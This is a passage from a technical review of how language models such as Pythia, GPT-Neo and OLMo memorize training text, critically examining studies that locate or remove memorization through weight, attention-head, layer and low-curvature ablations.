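| B | 0 | 40 | 40 | 15.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.1 |

Switching off A removes every recalled passage with almost no loss of general ability. If the researcher looks only at the last two columns, however, memorization seems entangled with general ability, because switching off A leaves most of the passages overall in place and the only way to remove them all raises perplexity by half. A search for the part with the largest average effect would also choose B over A.

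Mixing can also produce the opposite error. If the text used to measure perplexity contains few repeated patterns, switching off B might raise perplexity only to 10.2. B would then seem to be a dedicated memorization component, even though it stores none of the passages, because the model stops producing 60 of the 100 passages without it and shows little other harm.

The example assumes that the model has a separate part for recalled passages, which is what the two views disagree about. To test that assumption, researchers need to report the effects on guessed and recalled passages separately, and to tell the two apart by something better than overlap with the prefix. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the model with a second one trained on the same data minus one string. As the second model learns the language,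 its loss on the missing string falls, then rises again as it begins to memorize other strings. The lowest loss it reaches is taken as the best that general learning can do on that string. If the first model's loss on the string is lower still, it has memorized the string in what the paper calls the contextual sense.

This criterion would count the order of the tribes as memorized if the model could learn it only from the list. It is harder to apply than a fixed threshold because it requires training a second model. The control model in the Pythia experiments was a version of the same idea that needed less compute. When Huang and colleagues swapped states between models, they left out the tokens the control model could already predict, so guessed tokens can't explain the high reuse ratios they found.

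## Following memorized passages through Pythia's training

Pythia's public checkpoints let researchers follow how a model learns a passage during training instead of working backwards from the finished model. Eichin and colleagues used them to estimate how much each layer and each weight contributed to learning 64 memorized passages. Setting a tiny fraction of the weights to zero, starting with the most influential, was enough to stop recall, although they describe memorization as distributed across the model.

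### Splitting a change in loss into contributions

When the loss on a passage falls during a training step, the passage itself may have been in the batch. Other text in the batch could also have lowered the loss, by teaching the model similar wording or better English. To separate these effects, the researchers used a method that Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ExPLAIND*. For a passage x and a single training step, it gives

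ℓ(θ′; x) − ℓ(θ; x) = −Σ ‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ(x), u)

Here ℓ is the loss on the passage, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step. The sum runs over everything that moves the weights: each training sequence in the batch, the momentum left over from earlier batches, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each source, u is its share of the update, which the optimizer subtracts from the weights. Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from θ to θ′.

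Each term is the product of three factors. The sensitivity ‖Φ(x)‖ measures how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights, and ‖u‖ is the size of the change. The cosine measures how well the directions of Φ(x) and u align. It is 1 if the change goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, 0 if the change has no effect on the loss, and −1 if it goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

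For example, suppose the sensitivity is 2 and the batch contains the passage. The passage's own share of the update has size 0.01 and alignment 0.3, so it changes the loss by −2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = −0.006. The rest of the batch has size 0.1 and alignment −0.02, which adds 0.004, so the loss falls by 0.002 overall. If the next batch doesn't contain the passage and the other numbers stay the same, the loss rises by 0.004, which leaves it 0.002 higher than before the two updates.

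The gradient must be averaged because the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The researchers approximated this average using 100 points along the line. In an earlier test on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, using 100 points reproduced all of the model's answers, while using 10 reproduced 74.8%. Each term is a sum over individual weights, so researchers can divide it among layers or single weights.

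### Simulated updates at 33 checkpoints

The formula accounts exactly for all of training only if the researcher has every update. Pythia's developers saved only 154 checkpoints from 143,000 steps, so Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints. They used a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data and added the passages they were studying. The results show how the model would have responded to a passage at each checkpoint, not what happened when it actually trained on that passage.

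Eichin and colleagues also had to estimate the state of the optimizer, which Pythia's developers did not release. They used 256 other sequences to estimate the recent gradient sizes that Adam uses to scale its steps, and calculated that the resulting error in the update was about 4%, or under 10% if extreme gradients were common. They left out momentum, which is a bigger departure from real training because at Pythia's settings the current batch supplies only a tenth of the average gradient that Adam follows. The simulated updates still consistently lowered the loss on memorized passages and controls, as real updates should.

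The researchers studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and did most of their analysis on the 1B model. For each model, they sampled 32 recited passages (more than five copies in the training data) and 32 recollected ones (at most five). They also sampled two control groups of 32 passages that the finished model does not complete, using the same ranges of copies. They left out code, repeated phrases and passages with many digits, so the sample contains less text that a model could complete by following a pattern.

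The memorized passages came from the lists of 32-extractable text that Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) published with *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages they sampled from these lists, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Prashanth and colleagues had left out the list for the 160M model because it looked anomalous, but Eichin and colleagues used it.

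### An early gap between memorized passages and controls

In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited passages separated from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of tokens in memorized continuations, almost twice the share for controls.

Full recall took longer. Around the middle of training, the model could reproduce almost half of the memorized passages exactly. Some delay is inevitable because full recall requires every token to be right. A model that predicts each token correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, will reproduce only 52% of 32-token continuations without an error.

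The gap appears too early to come mostly from memory of the passages themselves. By step 1,000, the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, or 1% of its training data. If copies are scattered at random, a passage with five copies has about a 5% chance of having appeared by then, and a passage with one copy has a 1% chance. Recited passages are more likely to have appeared, but a passage would need about 270 copies to have a 50% chance of appearing by step 256.

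Near-copies elsewhere in the data could explain some of the early advantage. So could the researchers' choice of passages that the finished model completes perfectly, because this favours text that is easy to predict from the start.

Their classifier supports this reading. It used measurements from a single checkpoint to predict which of the 128 passages the finished model would memorize, and the researchers tested it only on passages left out of its training. Up to step 256, when the language model had trained on very few of the passages, the classifier was already right 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was presumably detecting properties of the text.

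Later in training, the decomposition added information beyond the loss. At step 10,000, a classifier using only the loss got 108 of the 128 passages right, and adding the decomposition raised this to 116. Accuracy peaked at step 40,000, with 123 passages right. The gain at step 10,000 was larger in the 6.9B model, from 99 to 113. However, the controls came from the end of the training data, so the classifier may partly have separated text the model had already trained on from text it hadn't.

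The researchers compared this timing with performance on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Scores first levelled off at around step 10,000, although the paper's discussion gives a figure nearer 5,000. The researchers concluded that memorization develops alongside or before basic grammar.

The shared-machinery view would predict this if the same learning served both abilities. But the loss on the controls also flattened at around step 5,000, so the model was getting better at nearly everything in this period, and the two abilities could have improved together without using the same weights.

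Separating memorization from general improvement requires a comparison with text the model has not trained on. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much the log-probability Pythia assigned to a training batch rose from just before the model trained on it to a later checkpoint, then subtracted the rise on held-out text over the same period. If the log-probability rises by 0.5 on the batch and 0.4 on the held-out text, memorization accounts for 0.1. By this measure, memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. It also depended on the learning rate and on when the batch appeared in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Pythia*, that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to memorization.

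Other studies suggest that much memorization happens after the first few thousand steps. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that models absorb new text best when they are 10% to 20% of the way through training. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested the 6.9B and 12B models after about 16% of training, using sequences the models had already seen. The models could reproduce only about half of those they would reproduce at the end of training. In the 12B model, the number of memorized passages grew throughout training, and Prashanth and colleagues found that the number of recollected passages grew fastest.

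### Lower layers and the cost of forgetting

Memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. Their alignment with their own updates was also highest there, and MLPs contributed more of it than any other type of component. MLPs contributed about twice as much for memorized passages as for the controls, so their large share is probably not just a result of holding many of the model's weights. The query, key and value matrices also contributed more for memorized passages. These results fit the large lower-layer gradients in GPT-Neo and the swaps in which the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 seemed to hold something specific to the injected passages.

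The four classes differed in how their gradients aligned with the updates:

| Class in Pythia-1B | Copies | Alignment with own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | At most 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Control, duplicated | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control | At most 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

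Training on a recited passage lowers its loss efficiently, but training on other text raises it again. Weight decay has a similar effect, and both effects are concentrated in layers 0 to 3. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model needs repeated copies to restore what it keeps losing. In their account, recollected passages occupy directions in the weights that training on other text barely changes, so a few copies are enough. Interference from other text was weaker in larger models, which fits the longer-lasting memorization that Lesci and colleagues measured.

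The model forgets, since passages that Wei and colleagues inserted only in the first quarter of training were gone by the end. It is less clear that stronger forgetting explains why recited passages need so many copies. Once the loss on a repeated passage has levelled off, the improvement from new copies must on average equal the forgetting caused by the other training data. So a passage that improves a lot with new copies will also show a lot of forgetting, even if fewer copies would have been enough to memorize it. Removing the copies midway through training and comparing how quickly the model forgets recited and recollected passages would help to settle this.

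The explanation for recollected passages is also incomplete, because other text barely disturbs the controls either, yet the model doesn't memorize them. Recollected passages align better with their own updates, but near-copies might also reinforce them, and the simulation would almost always miss these. A near-copy that occurs 50 times in 207 billion tokens has about a one in 2,000 chance of appearing in a given batch.

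### Zeroing 16,000 weights

Eichin and colleagues tested whether the weights involved in learning the passages are also necessary for recalling them. They ranked the weights by how much each had helped lower the loss, summed over the 64 memorized passages and all checkpoints up to a chosen step, then set the highest-ranked weights to zero. When they included the input embeddings, the controls degraded as quickly as the memorized passages, so the main tests excluded the embeddings.

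In Pythia-1B, when the researchers ranked the weights based on the first 2,000 steps, zeroing 0.02% of them stopped nearly all recall. With rankings that included later checkpoints, 0.002% was enough. That is about 16,000 of the model's 806 million weights outside the embeddings, or about as many as four MLP neurons have. The loss on the controls changed by less than 0.1, so perplexity rose by at most about 10%. The researchers found a fraction that worked in every model they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

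This result favours the dedicated-components view on two of the four tests, because recall stopped and predictions on other text changed little. But the researchers tested the ablation on the same 64 passages they had used to choose the weights. The 16,000 weights amount to 250 per passage, so they could be 64 separate groups, each important for one passage, rather than one mechanism that serves them all. Zeroing the same weights and testing recall of other memorized passages would distinguish the two. Biderman, Khan and colleagues recommend this kind of check for interpretability research in general.

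The exact-match criterion also means that a small drop in token accuracy can greatly reduce measured recall. If the model's accuracy on each token fell from 99% to 90%, and errors were independent, the share of 32-token continuations it completed exactly would fall from about 72% to 3%, though most of the text could still be recoverable. The researchers did not try altered prompts, which restored much of the text when Huang and colleagues tested other removal methods.

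A weight's score reflects how training on the passages would change it, but the ablation sets the weight to zero, which also erases the effects of training on everything else. Replacing the selected weights with the average of their group worked about as well as setting them to zero. A more specific test would set them to their values in a model trained without the passages.

The errors in the simulated updates matter less here than for the account of forgetting. They could have led the researchers to choose a less effective set of weights, but removing that set from the real model did stop recall.

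The small number of zeroed weights is compatible with Eichin and colleagues' finding of contributions throughout the network, because recall can depend on weights that store none of the text. Most of the zeroed weights were in the attention layers, although the MLPs had contributed most to learning the passages. Attention identifying the passage and the MLPs supplying its words would explain this, but the ranking may also favour layers in which a few weights have unusually large effects.

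### One head in the first layer

Recited passages also aligned with each other, so an update on one would tend to lower the loss on the rest. Until around step 20,000, most of this effect came from attention in the lower layers. The researchers zeroed the heads one at a time in the three attention layers where the effect was strongest.

Zeroing most heads made little difference, but zeroing head 0 in layer 0, the first layer, left only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected ones extractable. It also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25, which increased their perplexity by about 28%. These figures are probably for Pythia-1B, the paper's main example, though the appendix does not name the model beside them. The researchers report that ablating a single head can stop memorization in the models up to Pythia-1B's size.

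Selection bias is less of a concern for this result than for the sparse weights. Pythia-1B has eight heads per layer, so the researchers chose among only 24 candidates, and a head that affects nearly all of 64 passages will probably affect others like them. This suggests that recalling different passages depends on a shared component.

The head seems to have other functions too, since a 28% rise in perplexity on text the model hasn't memorized is large for one head out of 128. A head in the first layer reads token embeddings before any other layer has processed them, so it probably supplies basic information about the preceding words that later layers use for many purposes. Such broad damage can stop recall wherever the text is stored. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed randomly chosen heads from two larger Pythia models, extraction fell by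 more than three quarters and perplexity more than doubled.

Stoehr and colleagues never switched off or fine-tuned head 2 of GPT-Neo by itself, so the Pythia experiment is new evidence about single heads rather than a replication. The same search found no such head in Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism, so removing one is not enough. The number of heads alone can't explain the difference, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers of 16 heads. But the search covered only three layers in each model, and the layers with the strongest shared effect were higher up in the larger models, so it could have missed an important head near the bottom.

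## Switching off many attention heads, and comparing heads across models

If a large model has several copies of a mechanism for recall, a search that removes attention heads one at a time will miss it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed hundreds of heads at once from GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and from Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. They chose heads that were not needed for a benchmark, without looking at any memorized text. Recall fell by more than 80%, but the models predicted Wikipedia articles slightly better.

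### Learning which heads a benchmark doesn't need

The researchers gave each head a gate, which multiplies the head's output by 1 or 0. Each gate has an adjustable number α, and the head stays on while σ(α) is above 0.5, where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates, to minimize

max(0, L_gated − L_full − log r) + λ Σ σ(α)

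Here L_gated is the loss on benchmark text with the current gates, L_full is the loss with every head on, and r is the permitted ratio between the two perplexities. The researchers set r to 1, so the first term penalizes any rise in the loss. The second term adds a small penalty for each head that stays on. A head therefore tends to stay on only if switching it off would raise the benchmark loss. As with BalancedSubnet, training updates the gates as if there were no yes-or-no cutoff.

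All heads started switched on. The researchers trained the gates for 1,000 steps on batches of eight passages and kept the set that gave the lowest loss, relative to the full model, on any single batch. This rule favours gates that improve predictions of the benchmark text, so it is a mild form of training on that text. The final tests used a separate part of the benchmark.

### Recall and perplexity after pruning

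The table shows the results when the researchers chose heads using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column gives the number of passages that were still 32-extractable. The random results are averages over five selections.

| Model | Heads switched off | WikiText perplexity | Passages extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200, by gates | 9.16 | 473 |
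| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200, at random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024, by gates | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024, at random | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024, by gates | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024, at random | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Random pruning stops most recitation because it damages the model in general. Pruning with the gates stops about as much recitation without raising perplexity on WikiText, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the shared-machinery view. Unlike in many earlier experiments, the researchers can't have picked heads that happened to matter only for the passages they tested, because they didn't use the memorized passages to set the gates.

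One of the two sets of random-pruning results for GPT-2-XL is almost certainly wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates switched off 558 of the model's heads instead of 729. Yet for random pruning, the paper reports 140, 330 and 910 surviving passages at prefix lengths of 16, 32 and 50 tokens in both experiments. Averages over different random selections would almost never agree on all three counts, and in both Pythia models many more passages survived when fewer heads were off. The figure of 330 may therefore belong to either experiment. The high perplexity after random pruning doesn't depend on that figure, and the Pythia counts differ between the two experiments.

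The Pythia baselines also look too high. The researchers took 20,000 passages per model from the public lists of 32-extractable text and report that the unpruned models completed all of them, at all three prefix lengths. But Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce up to 20% of the passages they sampled from these lists. If the researchers did not recheck each passage, some they counted as lost may never have been extractable. This could account for only a small part of the fall.

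Exact matching also exaggerates the change in the model, because it counts a passage as lost after one wrong token. Longer prompts might recover more passages. After pruning with the WikiText gates, GPT-2-XL still reproduced 23% of passages from 50-token prefixes, compared with 9% from 32-token prefixes, although the continuation was also longer in the 50-token test. The researchers tested only greedy decoding from the original prefixes, and they describe the method as a way to suppress output, not as unlearning.

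The most serious limit is that the paper reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to prune it, so it doesn't show whether the WikiText version can still do LAMBADA, let alone arithmetic. A benchmark can miss large losses in other skills. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 40.6 percentage points, but its average score on four general benchmarks fell by only one point. Removing 729 heads that aren't needed for WikiText could destroy several such skills without affecting WikiText perplexity.

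### Why two sets of heads both work

The heads unnecessary for LAMBADA differed from those unnecessary for WikiText, but removing them also reduced recall. With the LAMBADA gates, GPT-2-XL still recalled 1,133 passages at 32 tokens, Pythia-2.8B recalled 6,995 and Pythia-6.9B recalled 7,222. Accuracy on LAMBADA changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The models recalled more passages than with the WikiText gates, but the LAMBADA gates also switched off fewer heads.

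Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads rather than dependent on one narrow group, because removing either of two different selections of heads suppresses it, and the effect grows with the number of heads removed.

However, a narrow group of heads could produce the same results. Suppose 20 heads only helped the model recite. Neither benchmark would depend on them, so both sets of gates would tend to switch them off, however much the sets differed otherwise. A larger set would be more likely to include all 20. The two sets for GPT-2-XL must share at least 87 heads, because 729 and 558 add to 1,287 and the model has only 1,200. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 339. The paper doesn't report the actual overlap.

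Switching off only the shared heads would be a direct test. If recall collapsed, a smaller group of heads would be responsible. If recall survived, and fell only as the researchers removed more heads from either set, the case for distributed memorization would be much stronger. Eichin and colleagues searched for a single decisive head in Pythia models above about one billion parameters and found none. This fits a distributed mechanism, but a group of 20 interchangeable heads would produce the same result.

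### Saturated attention and confident predictions

The researchers' explanation involves saturation, which they define as a head placing more than 95% of its attention on one position. A saturated head carries over the content of that position almost unmixed, and theoretical work on simplified transformers suggests that this lets attention act as a memory. Memorized passages produced 1.40 times as many cases of saturation as other text in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as many in GPT-2-XL. After pruning with the WikiText gates, the ratios fell to 1.22 and 1.32. In the unpruned models, saturated heads were also more likely to attend to the same position as each other when the text was memorized.

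Some of this saturation may have little to do with retrieving text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "sink" heads, which put superfluous attention on the token that marks the start of the text, and argues that they explain much of the redundancy in language models. These heads would count as saturated and agreeing with one another, and gates designed to remove redundant heads would probably remove many of them.

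Removing sink heads can't explain everything. The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more widely. On memorized text, total entropy in GPT-2-XL rose from 1,528 across all 1,200 heads to 1,664 across the 471 left after pruning. Entropy can't be negative, so at least some of the surviving heads must have spread their attention more widely after pruning. Pythia-2.8B shows the same pattern. Removing heads therefore changed how others worked, which makes it harder to attribute the loss of recall to the removed heads alone.

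The models also became less confident, as measured by the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. A gap of d means the first token is eᵈ times as probable as the second.

| Model | Memorized text, before | Memorized text, after | Other text, before | Other text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 8.79 | 3.60 | 2.01 | 1.86 |
| GPT-2-XL | 7.68 | 3.86 | 2.02 | 1.76 |

In Pythia-2.8B, the most probable token in a memorized passage was typically about 6,600 times as probable as the second most probable before pruning, and 37 times afterwards. Pruning had little effect on other text, which the researchers took as a sign that it affects memorization selectively.

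But they averaged the gap over the tokens the model generated, and once a pruned model departs from the memorized passage, it generates ordinary text. If Pythia-2.8B had followed the passages with its original confidence for a quarter of the positions and written ordinary text for the rest, the average would also be about 3.6. Part of the fall may therefore result from losing the passage rather than cause the loss.

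Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not match the comparison text for predictability either. They used passages that the model fails to complete, which are harder to predict almost by definition. A model might show the same saturation and confidence on any highly predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen. The researchers acknowledge that they need a matched comparison and that their evidence for the mechanism is only correlational.

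### Bypassing attention in the later layers

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) switched off attention in whole layers of GPT-Neo and Pythia models instead of choosing individual heads. They replaced the attention in one layer at a time with an operation that moves no information between positions, and left the layer's MLP in place. In the last quarter of the layers, this reduced recall with little loss on standard benchmarks. In earlier layers, it did more harm to general ability. They concluded that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization.

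Their additional results support a narrower conclusion. When they bypassed attention throughout any quarter of the network, exact recall fell almost to zero. Recall therefore depends on attention at every depth, and the later layers stand out because bypassing them does less damage. This is probably because a disturbance near the end passes through few further layers, so it has less opportunity to grow. The effect of bypassing single late layers was also weaker in larger models.

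Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, found a similar but weaker pattern when they pruned Pythia models by setting the smallest weights to zero. In the 12B model, pruning the first quarter of the layers reduced the share of extractable passages from 2.2% to 1.2% and raised perplexity from 7.42 to 8.79. Pruning the last quarter reduced the share to 1.0% and raised perplexity to 8.33. Pruning attention weights throughout the network reduced the share most, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity to 10.79.

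The difference between the first and last quarters is small, at 1.2% and 1.0%, or 60 and 50 of the 5,000 test passages. The baselines also vary more than they should. For the unpruned 410M model, the paper reports about 1.5% beside one level of pruning and 0.5% beside the other, although pruning can't affect an unpruned model. The results still favour the last quarter in all five model sizes, so the direction is more credible than the exact numbers.

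Bypassing later layers harms some tasks more than others. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on maths problems drops sharply when researchers remove middle or deep layers from Qwen and Llama models. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with some layers removed was still worse at reasoning and arithmetic after training on nearly 100 billion more tokens. These results show that deep layers contribute to abilities that easier benchmarks can miss. But both studies removed whole layers, including the MLPs, so bypassing attention alone may not do the same damage.

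### Important heads in six model families

Most of the evidence on attention heads comes from GPT-Neo and Pythia. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, extended it to OpenLLaMA, the code model StarCoder and three generations of OLMo, using passages that each model had memorized from its own training data. They replaced the output of one head at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer, then let the model generate the passage again. A head's importance is the share of the generated tokens that changed. (The printed formula counts tokens that stayed the same, but the researchers interpret a score of 0.15 as 15% of tokens changed.)

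For each kind of text, such as legal documents or web pages, the researchers took the most important 20% of heads. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in at least one. Two random sets would share 4% of all heads and together cover 36%, so the overlap expected by chance is 4/36, or about 11%.

The average overlap between different kinds of text was 14% to 29% in 16 of the 18 models. In Pythia 12B it was 15%, meaning two kinds of text shared about 26% of their important heads, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The exceptions were the 1B versions of Pythia and OLMo 2, at 46% and 52%. Overlap between passages of the same kind was much higher, from 58% to 97%, and tended to rise with model size. The researchers concluded that larger models have dedicated heads for memorizing each kind of text.

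Ties in the ranking might explain part of that rise. Removing one head from a larger model usually changes less of the output. In the first OLMo generation, removing a head from the first layer changed about 15% of tokens in the 1B model but only 5% in the 7B model. For many passages, most heads may therefore score exactly zero. If the ranking orders tied heads by their position in the network, it will select many of the same heads for every passage, whether or not they matter.

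In some models, a few heads were important for every kind of text. These made up about 1.4% of the heads in OLMo 3 32B, but Pythia 12B and the two larger StarCoder models had none. Chen and colleagues suggest that such heads serve memorization itself.

The experiment has no comparison with ordinary text, so it would also pick out heads that a model needs to write any text. Bair and colleagues found such "universal" heads in the first two layers of all three Llama models they tested and two of three Qwen models. Switching off one of them in Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths scores by 81 percentage points and general benchmark scores by 38, and often made the model repeat itself. A model in that state would also fail to recite memorized text. A head that matters for reciting legal documents, code and web pages is therefore at least as likely to be part of the general machinery as to specialize in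 memory.

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it makes little sense to compare heads with the same number across separately trained models. Chen and colleagues instead averaged importance over each layer and compared how the average changed with depth. The profiles of different Pythia models were very similar, with a score close to 0.9, and importance generally fell from the early layers to the late ones. The three OLMo generations also resembled one another. Profiles differed more between families, and StarCoder's differed most. The main feature the families shared was high importance in the first layers.

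The researchers attribute these differences to each family's data, architecture and training. The test passages could also contribute, because StarCoder recited only code while the other models recited a mixture of code and prose. Testing every model on passages that all of them have memorized, such as common software licences, would remove the difference in passages.

### Early routing and late output

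Chen and colleagues propose that recall has two stages, with early layers identifying the memorized content and routing it forward, and later layers turning it into a prediction. They based this partly on converting the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The probability of the correct token rose slowly at first and then sharply in the later layers. This happened for both memorized and other text, so the late rise seems to be a general feature of how models produce output. Memorized tokens reached much higher probabilities, often well before the final layer.

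In a second experiment, the researchers added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer. The attention heads' outputs changed most in the early layers and partly recovered in later ones, but less so for memorized passages. The researchers take this as a sign that recall needs more precise early signals than ordinary prediction does.

Neither experiment shows where the model retrieves the text. The first shows the layer at which a prediction becomes readable as a token, which could be many layers after the relevant information arrived. In the second, noise that enters at the first layer will disturb the early layers most, regardless of their function. The weaker recovery of memorized passages is more informative, though it doesn't identify the parts responsible.

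The hypothesis fits the state swaps on Pythia, which were consistent with storage in a few low layers and general machinery above them. It would also explain why bypassing attention in late layers disrupts recitation even if the text is stored in lower layers.

Repeating Menta and colleagues' experiment separately on guessed and recalled passages could distinguish this hypothesis from the explanation in *Guess or Recall?*. If early and late layers carry out two stages of one process, bypassing attention in either should disrupt recalled passages. If guessed and recalled passages depend on different layers, bypassing early attention should mainly affect guessed passages, and bypassing late attention should mainly affect recalled ones.

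## Removing low-curvature weight directions in OLMo-2

Heads, neurons and layers are easy to switch off, but a model's functions may not be divided along those lines. Recalling a passage could involve thousands of neurons but depend on only a few patterns of activity across them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns as directions within weight matrices. In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, they removed the directions that affect the loss least on average. The edited model stopped reciting most memorized text and kept nearly all its logical reasoning ability, but it became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

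### Loss curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, so a small step of size ε in direction d changes the loss by about

½ ε² × dᵀHd

Here H is the Hessian, which contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights, and dᵀHd is the curvature in direction d. A step of 0.1 along d raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by 0.00005 if it is 0.01.

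Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example tends to be sharply curved. A small change to the weights that encode an exact string can stop the model from reproducing it, whereas a general rule usually survives small changes. Some of these studies measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights, and the link between curvature and memorization can be weak for individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature can show when an image generator starts to memorize, but not how often it copies a particular image.

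Averaging curvature over many passages reverses the pattern. Suppose that a direction matters for only one passage in 10,000, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the rest. Its average curvature is 100/10,000 = 0.01. A direction that the model uses for every passage, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average curvature of 1. The shared direction therefore has a hundred times more curvature on average, even though it has a hundred times less on the memorized passage.

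This suggests looking for memorized text among the directions with the lowest average curvature. However, a low average shows only that few passages in the sample depend on a direction. The direction might help the model recite a poem, name the head of a small company or add two numbers, or it might do nothing. A direction used for memorized text could also have a high average if the text is common enough. If 100 of the 10,000 passages were copies of the same text, its direction would average 1, like the shared direction.

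### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

The full Hessian is too large to compute for a language model. A single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to make training more efficient. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including compressing models and tracing their outputs to training data.

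K-FAC needs two quantities for each weight matrix. Let a be the vector that enters the matrix at one token position, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The method averages their products over many positions:

A = average of aaᵀ  
G = average of ggᵀ  
F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights. Here it serves as an estimate of the Hessian. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. For the matrix with a million weights, A and G together have only two million entries.

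The eigenvectors of A are patterns in the input, and each eigenvalue μ is the average squared strength of its pattern. The eigenvectors of G are patterns in the output, and each eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the loss is to its pattern. An input pattern vⱼ and an output pattern uᵢ define one component of the weight matrix, uᵢvⱼᵀ, which produces uᵢ in proportion to the strength of vⱼ in the input. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. A component therefore has low curvature if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if its output barely affects the loss.

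K-FAC multiplies two averages without accounting for whether the input pattern and the sensitivity to the output occur together, so some directions may look flatter than they are. Suppose the pattern and the sensitivity each have a squared strength of 1 at 1% of positions and zero elsewhere. K-FAC estimates a curvature of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If they always coincide, as they might in a memorized passage, the true value is 0.01, a hundred times higher.

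Confident predictions can also make a direction look flat. To compute the gradients, Merullo and colleagues sampled the next token from the model's predictions instead of using the token in the text. If the model assigns a token probability p, the curvature with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 99%. So memorized text that the model predicts with near certainty may add little to the average, even if it is common in the sample.

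### The edit

OLMo 2's MLPs have three weight matrices each. The "gate" and "up" matrices read the residual stream and together determine each neuron's activation, and the "down" matrix writes the result back. Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, or six of the 96 MLP matrices in the 32-layer model. For each matrix W, the procedure was:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text, in sequences of 512 tokens, and compute A and G.
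2. Find the eigenvectors of A and G, and put them in the columns of two matrices, U_A and U_G.
3. Rewrite the weights in terms of these directions, as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ in W.
4. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, and keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total.
5. Set the other entries of C to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

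Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean removing most of the components. If the eigenvalues of G are 4 and 1 and those of A are 5 and 1, the four products are 20, 5, 4 and 1. The largest product is two-thirds of the total, so the edit would keep that component and remove the other three.

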